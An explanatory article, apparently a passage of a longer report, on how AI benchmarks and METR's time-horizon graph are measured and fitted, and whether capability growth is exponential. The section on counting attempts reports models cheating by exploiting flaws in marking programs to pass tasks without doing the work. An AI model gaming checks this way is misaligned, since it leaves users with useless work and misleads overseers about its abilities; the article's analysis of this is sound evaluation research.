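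*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concluded that scoring rules explain some but not all reported cases of emergence. The clearest evidence for real jumps comes from single skills in models far smaller than commercial ones. A broad benchmark averages many skills, so its score can rise smoothly even if each skill appears suddenly, provided they appear at different times. A smooth line is therefore weak evidence against any particular ability arriving suddenly.

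### Tests that start near zero

The choice of questions can also make progress on a benchmark look like a sudden breakthrough. Humanity's Last Exam tried candidate questions on the leading models of the time and kept those that the models failed. This was a sensible way to keep the test from going out of date at once, but it guaranteed low scores at the start.

Suppose a model tries 1,000 candidate questions. It always solves 700 of them, solves another 100 half the time and never solves the remaining 200, so its score is 75%. The organisers discard every question it got right, which leaves about 50 of the uncertain ones and all 200 of the impossible ones. When the model takes the finished test, it gets about 25 of the 250 right, or 10%. The model hasn't become worse, and it scores above zero only because it failed some of the uncertain questions by bad luck the first time.

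Now suppose a newer model solves all the uncertain questions and half of the impossible ones. Its score on the original 1,000 rises from 75% to 90%, while its score on the filtered test rises from 10% to 60%. Both describe the same improvement, but the second would make a far more dramatic headline. The rise on Humanity's Last Exam from 13.4% to 44.7% is good evidence that models got better at hard questions, but the low starting score mostly reflects which questions the organisers kept.

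Filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, a model that solves it correctly will appear to fail, so the question stays in the test. Twenty faulty questions would make up 2% of the original 1,000 and 8% of the final 250.

### Ceilings, leaks and broken questions

A percentage also has to flatten as it approaches 100. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark, was about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A later model that made only a tenth as many mistakes would score about 99.8%, which would look like a plateau on a graph of the scores.

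The two ends of that line come from different sets of questions. The original tier had 50 problems, and in June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A correction can raise scores even if the models haven't improved, but it can't explain much of this rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the 5% score would rise to only about 9% with those problems removed.

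A line that flattens well below 100% is more interesting because it may show a real limit, but the remaining questions may also be broken, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark gives a model a software project's code and a description of a problem, then runs tests on the model's fix. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

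That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct fix, a perfect programmer would score 84%. The true ceiling is probably higher, since a faulty test may accept some correct fixes and reject others. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked out the problems most likely to be faulty.

The audit found a second fault, which pushes scores in the opposite direction. Leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so they could repeat a known solution instead of working one out. If a model can solve half of all new problems but remembers the answers to 20% of the test, it will score 60%. If its successor is no better but remembers 40%, it will score 70%. Scores can therefore rise without any improvement in ability if each new model remembers more of the test, while faulty tests make the line level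 off too early. OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" that September.

### Joining benchmarks into one index

Because each benchmark is useful for only a few years, a long-term graph has to connect several of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. It uses item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that simultaneously estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions.

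In the version behind the ECI, each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which describes how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. The formula connecting them is:

ln(success rate / failure rate) = *a* × (*C* − *D*)

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The next table shows the expected scores of three imaginary models on an easy benchmark and a hard one, both with a slope of 1.

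| Capability | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

Capability rises by 2 each time, but progress seems to be ending on the easy benchmark and speeding up on the hard one. In practice, Epoch AI has only the scores, with many gaps because few models have taken every test. It uses a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores. The method can then place an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they never took the same test.

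This works only if enough models have taken neighbouring benchmarks and scored between the floor and the ceiling on both. If every model that took the hard test had scored 99% or more on the easy one, the data would be of little use for estimating the difference in difficulty between the two. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. If models improve quickly at mathematics and slowly at writing, the index will depend on how many benchmarks of each kind it contains.

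The units of the ECI have no natural meaning. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores the same. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167. That gap is 11% on this scale but could be 1% or 100% with a different zero point, so it doesn't show that Astra is 11% more capable. Nguyen and Fithian, who re-analysed METR's time horizons, describe this as a trade-off of combining so many benchmarks. A time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time.

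A straight line on the ECI means models gained about the same number of points each year. It doesn't show whether ability is growing linearly or exponentially. In the table above, each rise of 2 in capability multiplies the odds of success on either benchmark by about 7.4, so plotting the odds instead of capability would turn the same straight line into a hockey stick.

A sudden change of slope is more informative than a gradual one. Smoothly stretching the vertical axis can bend a straight line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a sharp corner. A corner could still come from a change in the mix of benchmarks, so it is worth checking whether it remains after leaving out each benchmark in turn.

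## How METR's time-horizon graph is made and what weakens it

A time horizon is easier to interpret than an ECI score, but it depends on which tasks METR chose, how quickly a fairly small group of people completed them, and what curve METR fits to the AI models' successes and failures.

### From a task to a point on the graph

METR's original 170 tasks came from three collections. HCAST supplied most of the tasks between one minute and 16 hours long, RE-Bench added long machine-learning research problems, and METR wrote 66 very short tasks to also measure old, weak models. The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families of related tasks. Each task has written instructions, such as to train a classifier, and a program that marks the result as a success or failure.

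METR then times skilled professionals on the tasks, usually over about four attempts per task. It ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make the task lengths about 25% longer.

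Each AI model attempts the same tasks several times without human help. METR records whether the model succeeded but not how long it took, and models are usually much faster than people. A four-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person four hours, not to how long a model can work alone.

Models don't succeed at everything up to a certain length and fail at everything beyond it, so METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

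ln(success rate / failure rate) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the human time in minutes. The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, which are zero when success and failure are equally likely. The number α is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. Setting the log-odds to zero gives log₂(*t*) = α/β, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

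For an imaginary model with α = 4 and β = 0.5, the curve gives these success rates:

| Human time | Log-odds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 | 98% |
| 4 minutes | 3 | 95% |
| 16 minutes | 2 | 88% |
| 64 minutes | 1 | 73% |
| 256 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes | −1 | 27% |

The 50% horizon is 256 minutes, a little over four hours. At 80% success the odds are four to one, and ln 4 is 1.386. Solving 1.386 = 4 − 0.5 × log₂(*t*) gives an 80% horizon of about 37 minutes. The same results on the same tasks therefore produce very different horizons depending on the chosen success rate.

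The ratio between the two horizons depends only on β. It is 6.8 in this example and would be 2.6 if β were 1. On the original suite, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Their ratio of 10.7 implies a β of about 0.41, so Opus 4.5's success rate fell even more slowly with task length than the imaginary model's.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the two horizons are not independent measurements. Suppose a new model does better than its predecessor on very long tasks and equally well on short ones. The extra successes flatten the curve, which can lower the fitted success rate on short tasks, so the 80% horizon may fall even though the new model is no worse at anything. METR acknowledges this and calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought". It recommends a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

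Finally, METR plots each model's 50% horizon on a logarithmic axis against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. METR doesn't use the release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't build exponential growth into the results.

When METR switched to Time Horizon 1.1, it didn't re-test the models from before 2023. It combined its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models and got the same doubling time as before, 196 days, though the points fitted a straight line slightly less well. The match is mildly reassuring, but both lines used the same early estimates, so the two results were likely to be similar.

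### The March 2026 correction

A curve fitted to a small number of results can come out implausibly steep by chance. A common remedy is to penalize steeper curves. METR's software did this by subtracting the sum of the squared slopes (β) from its measure of fit, and METR (2026) reported in March that this had made every curve slightly too flat.

The penalty's effect on a model's 50% horizon depended on how strong the model was. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. With a β of 0.5, its curve crosses 50% at 6.8 hours. If the penalty flattens the curve by lowering β to 0.45, it crosses at 8.5 hours, which is about a quarter longer. For a weak model, most of the evidence comes from tasks it usually fails, so a flatter curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The penalty therefore raised the strongest models' 50% horizons and lowered the weakest models', which slightly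 exaggerated growth. It also generally lowered the 80% horizons.

The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 20% cut equals about 42 days of progress. That matters when comparing two models released in the same season, but hardly matters for a trend that covers several years.

### The people behind the task lengths

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* is one of the harshest criticisms. He argues that METR based its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers and that it is hard to identify anything of substance that the benchmark measures. He also objects that many of the tasks are contrived, though he credits METR with being open about that.

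METR concedes part of the point about the testers. In its statement of limitations, it describes them as skilled professionals but says top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. With faster testers, the same task would count as shorter, and every model that solved it would get a shorter horizon. METR says different reasonable conventions for measuring human time could change horizons by more than 25%.

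This is a serious objection to reading a single horizon literally, but a weaker one to the trend. If every task length were overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too. On a logarithmic axis, the whole line would be one doubling too high, but its slope would be the same. Predictions of when models will reach a given horizon would be early by one doubling time.

An error in the task times changes the slope only if it grows or shrinks with task length. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 6.5 times in 986 days. If the short times were right but the long ones were double their actual length, the true rise would be 5.5 doublings, and each would have taken about 179 days instead of 151.

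ErnestScribbler (2026) tested many such possibilities in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR treats each task length as exact, even if it is based on one or two people's times. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

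METR discards failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task may take longer than that. METR's defence is that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Discarding them therefore makes models look weaker, so METR's choices don't all favour a dramatic result.

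ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data needed to do so. If METR did assign tasks this way, the times recorded for the harder tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks, and the graph would understate growth.

### Task lengths that nobody measured

METR used an expert's estimate of the completion time for 29% of the 228 tasks (about 66) because they had too few valid human attempts. Human timing data is scarcest at the task lengths where current models are being tested. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human times.

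METR argues that random errors in experts' estimates of task length largely cancel out, so overestimating some tasks and underestimating others changes the fitted curve little. METR's own tests with added noise confirmed this. The task lengths also span a factor of about 10,000, so even an error that grew with length would only modestly affect the long-run doubling time.

Errors in estimated task lengths matter more for recent growth than for the long-run trend. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, pointed out that if experts consistently overestimate or underestimate how long the longer tasks take, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. The long-run trend runs from seconds to hours, but the models released in 2025 cover a much narrower range, so a twofold error is a larger share of the change.

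### Too few difficult tasks

Long tasks are expensive to write and time, so METR has never had many. *How to game the METR plot* noted that only six tasks in the original data took people between two and four hours, and most of those were cybersecurity contests. A developer could train a model heavily on such contests and raise its time horizon without improving it much at other work. The post suggested that limiting a model's cybersecurity skills could also lower its time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of those tasks, perhaps because Anthropic was being careful about dangerous cybersecurity skills.

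METR admits that it can't easily rule out that models were trained, deliberately or accidentally, on tasks similar to its tests. Any task that a program can mark is also suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewarded for success, and AI companies build large numbers of these tasks. METR says it would have to make its tests more realistic than the companies' training material to avoid overestimating models.

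The shortage of long tasks also makes the estimates imprecise. To calculate a confidence interval, METR repeatedly draws a random sample of its tasks, refits the curve and records how much the horizon changes. On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5's interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the upper end was 11 times the lower. Time Horizon 1.1, which had more long tasks, reduced that ratio to about 4.

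The improvement didn't last, because the models also got better. In its February progress report, METR (2026) wrote that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated. METR can estimate a model's horizon accurately only if the model fails enough of the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, which is why its confidence interval was so wide. Lee reported that METR's David Rein insisted people should take the warnings about measurement noise literally.

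Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable than the models' separate confidence intervals suggest, because models tend to fail the same tasks and an unusually hard sample of tasks lowers both horizons. Even so, METR says it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

Gregory Lewis objected that converting scores to time horizons can turn small differences in the share of tasks models solve into large ratios between their horizons. This problem gets worse near the top of the suite. Suppose, for example, that the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 minute to 34 hours, and every model has a β of 0.5.

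| 50% time horizon | Score on the whole suite |
|---|---|
| 4.3 hours | 69% |
| 8.5 hours | 76% |
| 17 hours | 82% |
| 34 hours | 87% |
| 68 hours | 91% |
| 137 hours | 94% |

A model must raise its success rate by 7 percentage points to move from a 4.3-hour horizon to 8.5 hours, but by only 3 points to move from 68 hours to 137. On a suite of 228 tasks, 3 points is about seven tasks, so a few faulty tasks, or a few that suit one developer's training, could double a strong model's horizon. The last two horizons in the table are longer than any task in the suite, so they come entirely from extending the curve.

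METR doesn't claim that its individual estimates are precise. It says the important result is the slope over several orders of magnitude, which changes little if an estimate is off by a factor of two. This is a good defence of the trend since 2019, but it does little to support claims that progress sped up in the last few months, because those claims depend mostly on the newest points, which are the least certain.

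### Counting attempts in which the model cheats

Even counting successes can require judgement, because a model can cheat by getting a passing mark without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the marking program. METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours for the same attempts, depending on how METR treated cheating.

The range can be this large because the curve magnifies differences in success rates. For example, a model might make 100 attempts at long tasks, of which 40 succeed honestly, 30 succeed by cheating and 30 fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if METR leaves out the attempts with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a β of 0.4, the difference between 40% and 70% corresponds to 3.1 doublings of task length, or a factor of almost nine.

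Someone who wants to give the model real work would reasonably count cheating as failure, since a program that passes the test without doing the task is useless to them. But a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so this rule can underestimate its ability. Leaving out the cheated attempts usually overstates its ability if it cheats mostly on tasks it can't do. METR said its June figures were not robust, and no statistical correction could have fixed that without a decision about what counts as success.

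### Half the time and most of the time

Critics also object to the graph's 50% success standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the estimate of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by calling 50% a low bar. He said the main problem with generative AI was reliability, which the graph doesn't address. At 80% success, the model's horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam.

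Witkin also noted that models improve at a similar rate when the standard is 80% success instead of 50%, so the stricter standard lowers the line more than it changes the slope. If the 80% line sits two doublings below the 50% line and both double every 131 days, models meet the 80% standard on tasks of any given length about nine months after they meet the 50% standard. That delay is significant for an employer but makes little difference to a forecast that covers decades.

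METR agrees that some tasks aren't worth automating unless the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially if people can't easily check the result. The imaginary model, whose 50% horizon is over four hours, reaches 98% only on tasks of about one minute.

METR can't reliably measure horizons at success rates as high as 99%. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, more than its entire suite has now. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, no model could score above 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. Marcus is right that a 50% success rate is little evidence of dependable work, but the data also don't show how far models are from doing dependable work.

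*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and hard ones lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Suppose the imaginary model has an 80% chance on a typical 37-minute task. If half of such tasks are easier by two units of log-odds and half are harder by two, its chances are 97% on the easier half and 35% on the harder half, which average to 66%. The model would average 80% on tasks of about 9 minutes.

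The effect is real, but a tenfold correction seems too large for METR's original method. METR fits its curve to results from easy and hard tasks together, so the variation should already flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon. The correction would change forecast dates by at most about a year, according to the post's calculation.

### A flexible curve in place of a straight line

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in their October 2026 re-analysis of METR's public results.

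Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(*t*) in the formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of smooth pieces. The spline could be steep in some places and nearly flat in others, but it could never fall, so a longer task could not count as easier on average. METR had already tried splines without improving its predictions. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because METR fitted a separate spline for each AI model, which left little data for each curve. They used a single shape for all 26 models.

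Their fuller version also used item-response theory to give each task its own difficulty. One hour-long task could be harder than another, and difficulty could be correlated among tasks from the same family.

The fuller version also gave less weight to repeated attempts, because they are not fully independent. Under METR's simpler assumptions, a model's attempts at a task should all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. In the data, this happened 83% of the time. A model that has solved a task once will probably solve it again, so the tenth attempt adds much less information than the first.

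A more flexible curve always fits the existing data at least as closely, even if it is only fitting noise. To guard against this, Nguyen and Fithian used cross-validation. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each method to four groups and used it to predict the results in the fifth, repeating this until every group had been the test group. Because each family stayed in one group, no method could do well just by having been fitted to a nearly identical task.

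Nguyen and Fithian judged the predictions with proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability. One of these, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, so lower is better. A method that predicts an 80% chance of success scores 0.04 if the model succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. They combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks, which gave 12 comparisons.

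On all 12 comparisons, both of their versions produced better estimates than the baseline, a variant of METR's method that gives every model the same β. That baseline had beaten METR's usual method on 11 of the 12. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

These models changed most because their horizons fall in or near the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. A model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly better than one with a 4-minute horizon on tasks of any length.

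Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the period that has attracted the most attention, METR's estimates doubled 6.5 times, and 3.1 of those doublings were between 3.5 and 30 minutes. Almost half of the rise on the logarithmic axis is therefore in a range where the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to its difficulty. The rise from 30 minutes to several hours is better evidence of improvement.

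Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's original points, and closer to them than the new time horizons were. METR estimates a model's ability from its results on every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on the estimate. The error arises when the formula converts ability into human time. METR's graph may therefore show general ability on its software tasks well but have slightly wrong labels on the vertical axis.

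Nguyen and Fithian tested only how well human time predicts difficulty and whether equal multiples of that time mean equal progress. They assumed that the tasks represent real software work and that the human times are meaningful, so they didn't answer Witkin. They don't dispute the exponential growth that METR observed.

Task length predicts difficulty well across METR's software suite as a whole, but it may not elsewhere. When METR tried the method on video understanding, the time humans needed for a task had little connection with AI success. OpenAI found no connection between success and price on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, even though more expensive jobs should take more hours. METR says in its statement of limitations that it still doesn't know why.

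Horizons also vary widely by subject. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If the software horizon is four hours, the horizon for those tasks is about 2 to 6 minutes. The claim that "AI can do four-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete without the kind of task and the success rate.

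### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR's existing suite only had tasks of up to about 30 hours, so it could no longer measure the best models well. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements using a set of tasks called TH2. According to Newsroom America, which summarised an MIT Technology Review article from the same day, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including the tests of judgement on which models did badly.

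METR reportedly puts the new doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which implies that the time horizon grows tenfold each year. That lies between two of the doubling times in its January table, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Because the tasks and the models have both changed, the difference from either figure isn't good evidence that progress has recently sped up or slowed down.

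The new tasks should ease the shortage of difficult problems, since strong models can again fail some of them. But their human completion times are estimated, according to Newsroom America, which makes METR more dependent on estimates. If experts think a task takes 200 hours and it takes 100, every model's results on it will count for too much. Nguyen and Fithian also warned that longer tasks might contain another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, that the usual straight-line fit would not reveal.

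Kinniment and colleagues included robustness checks and published separate appendices on difficulty estimates, human timing and time-horizon diagnostics, the parts of the method that critics had questioned most. More human attempts would test the new task lengths most directly, but four attempts at one 200-hour task would take 800 hours of skilled work and cost $80,000 at $100 an hour, and some would probably fail.

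## Whether the points follow an exponential, an S-curve or something faster

Even perfectly measured time horizons would not settle how the trend will continue, because several kinds of curve can pass close to the same points. METR fits a straight line on a logarithmic axis, which assumes exponential growth. Some critics think the points already follow an S-curve, and some forecasters expect faster-than-exponential growth.

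### Why a close fit is weak evidence about the future

METR's original line had an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounted for 98% of the variation among the points. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports that METR took this as strong evidence of exponential growth.

The wrong curve can also have a high R². The table shows three imaginary technologies that each doubled nine times in six years. One sped up steadily, one kept a constant pace and one slowed down steadily. The third column gives the R² of a straight line fitted to yearly measurements on a logarithmic axis.

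| Doublings in year 1 | Doublings in year 6 | R² | Growth over the next three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 147-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 23-fold |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 3.5-fold |

The line misses the first and last technologies by at most half a doubling, which hardly lowers R² because total growth is nine doublings.

A more useful check is whether the points miss the line in a pattern. If growth is speeding up, the points lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. If growth is slowing, the pattern is reversed. But METR's estimates can be off by a factor of two, so noise could easily hide such a pattern.

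### Putting a curve to the test

Forecasters can fit different curves to the same points. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. An S-curve is harder to rule out because, with a very high ceiling, it is almost identical to an exponential and can therefore always fit about as well. It also has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two, so a slightly better fit may only reflect the extra number.

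A backtest is more demanding because it uses only earlier data to predict later results. For example, METR's January figures for GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet give a doubling time of 174 days. An exponential at that rate predicts 178 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, just inside METR's interval of 170 to 729 minutes. It fails for Claude Opus 4.6, where it predicts 4 hours and METR's interval is 5 to 66 hours. A fair backtest would repeat this from many starting dates, since a forecaster who tries only one might pick one that works.

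The starting date also affects the apparent shape of the growth. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Those figures could come from continuous acceleration or from a single lasting change of pace, after which growth is exponential again. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts.

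Telling them apart takes enough data on both sides of the change. Epoch AI looked for such a break in several measures and found acceleration in three. It found none in WeirdML V2, another benchmark, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The choice of models also affects the estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier estimate, which left out newer, unreleased models, was 1.7.

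Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but that the internal models can't. METR cautioned that growth may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders can't settle this by fitting their own curves.

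A forecast should also include a date and a range, so that people can tell if it fails. Cotra (2026) revisited one such forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, she expected the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she went higher in case growth had sped up. By early March, after METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she considered her forecast much too conservative.

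### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani made the most detailed case that METR's points fit an S-curve. They used METR's original estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Their first curve has the standard logistic form:

time horizon = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* sets the steepness and *t*₀ is the date of the inflection point. METR had reported that the inflection point of an S-curve would be far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

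The way they fitted the curve probably explains much of the difference. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared errors in the time horizons themselves, while METR fits their logarithms. Suppose a curve predicts half the true time horizon for two models, one with a horizon of 4 minutes and the other 120 minutes. The errors are 2 and 60 minutes, and their squares are 4 and 3,600, so the second error counts 900 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, both errors count equally. A fit to the raw values therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models, and it can be badly wrong for the early ones without adding much to the total squared error.

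METR's uncertainty is a good reason to fit the logarithms of the time horizons rather than the raw values. In its January table, the upper end of the 95% interval is 4.3 times the lower end for both GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The errors grow roughly in proportion to the time horizon, so a two-hour miss on a strong model may be no more surprising than a two-minute miss on a weak one. The raw fit has the advantage of giving little weight to early models such as GPT-2, whose two-second horizon is little help in deciding whether growth slowed in 2025. But it gives the most weight to the newest points, which are the noisiest in absolute terms.

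Measured in raw minutes, the S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. That comparison is biased toward the S-curve because it has an extra adjustable number and was fitted to minimise this error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair when the curves were fitted in different ways, and that they tested their curves on the data used to fit them.

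Their curve does make a testable prediction. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR figures of 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, from July. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection on 6 June, which implies a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the fit. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes on the same set of tasks, 40% above the ceiling. That was a warning sign, but the lower end of METR's interval, 1 hour 49 minutes, was below the ceiling.

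Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours is 3.5 times the ceiling. However, METR had enlarged its task suite by then, which raised GPT-5's estimate by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same amount gives 5.3 hours, which was also the lower end of Opus 4.6's interval, so the S-curve was still barely possible. Lee warned at the time that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, three times the adjusted ceiling. METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable, but the error would have to be very large for this particular S-curve to be correct.

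The exponential that Ge and colleagues were criticising did no better. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, METR's original seven-month doubling time predicts about 3 hours a year later, almost the same as the S-curve. Opus 4.6 was far above both predictions. A forecaster can make the exponential fit the later data by shortening its doubling time, or make the S-curve fit by moving its inflection point later and raising its ceiling. The later data ruled out an inflection point in June 2025, but one in 2028 is still possible.

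### Multiplying two S-curves

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting because it includes a reason for growth to slow. It separates a model's base ability, which comes mainly from pre-training, from its ability to reason step by step before answering:

time horizon = *c* × base × (1 + *g* × reasoning)

The numbers *c* and *g* are constants, and the reasoning term is zero for models that don't reason. Base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve over time. The two abilities multiply because reasoning adds much more to a good base model than to a weak one.

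On this account, base ability was already levelling off when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and reasoning then kept the combined curve rising. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's original projection until about 3 July 2026 and then falls below it.

They also proved that, in a simplified case, a product of several S-curves grows exponentially at first, then slows and reaches a plateau. With three equally steep S-curves, all three contribute to growth before the first inflection, and one stops contributing at each inflection. The doubling time should therefore get longer each time, but METR's doubling time got shorter. The fitted model can still produce a speed-up, because its reasoning term starts only when reasoning models appear.

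Ge and colleagues also tried exponential growth for both components, and found a typical error of 54 minutes, compared with 14 for the S-curves. This is weaker evidence for S-curves than it looks, because the shape of the curves can't explain the whole gap. With a very small reasoning term, the exponential version is almost the same as METR's single exponential, which had a typical error of 18 minutes. The exponential version's error was three times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted their models to successes and failures on individual tasks, but then measured the errors in raw minutes.

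METR's original line gives about 5 hours for July 2026, and the model closely follows it, but Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February. The real points rose above both curves before the two were supposed to separate.

Another test doesn't depend on the exact level. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, and both components had passed theirs by 6 June 2026. If the model is right, the best time horizon can therefore never reach four times its value on that date.

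The November 2026 results suggest that progress hasn't slowed, but they don't settle the question. Newsroom America described continued exponential gains on some tasks, and the reported doubling time was 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would quadruple in a little over seven months, by about mid-January 2027. An average rate fitted over a longer period could hide a slowdown that began in June, so it would be more useful to compare models released before and after that month. The November results also found that models are weak at judgement, but a low score at one date doesn't show that progress has slowed.

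Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said that nobody had yet validated the assumption that abilities multiply. They also pointed out that their model has only two components and has a plateau built in unless a new breakthrough arrives. Their conclusion that the increase "is not exponential" is stronger than those caveats allow. They showed that the data available in February 2026 could support very different forecasts, but both of their curves have performed poorly since.

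### The case for faster than exponential growth

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over much of the work of AI research. The forecasters gave some probability to an exponential curve and some to a superexponential one, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. One reason to expect a superexponential curve is that AI could speed up its own development. Another is the way time horizons work.

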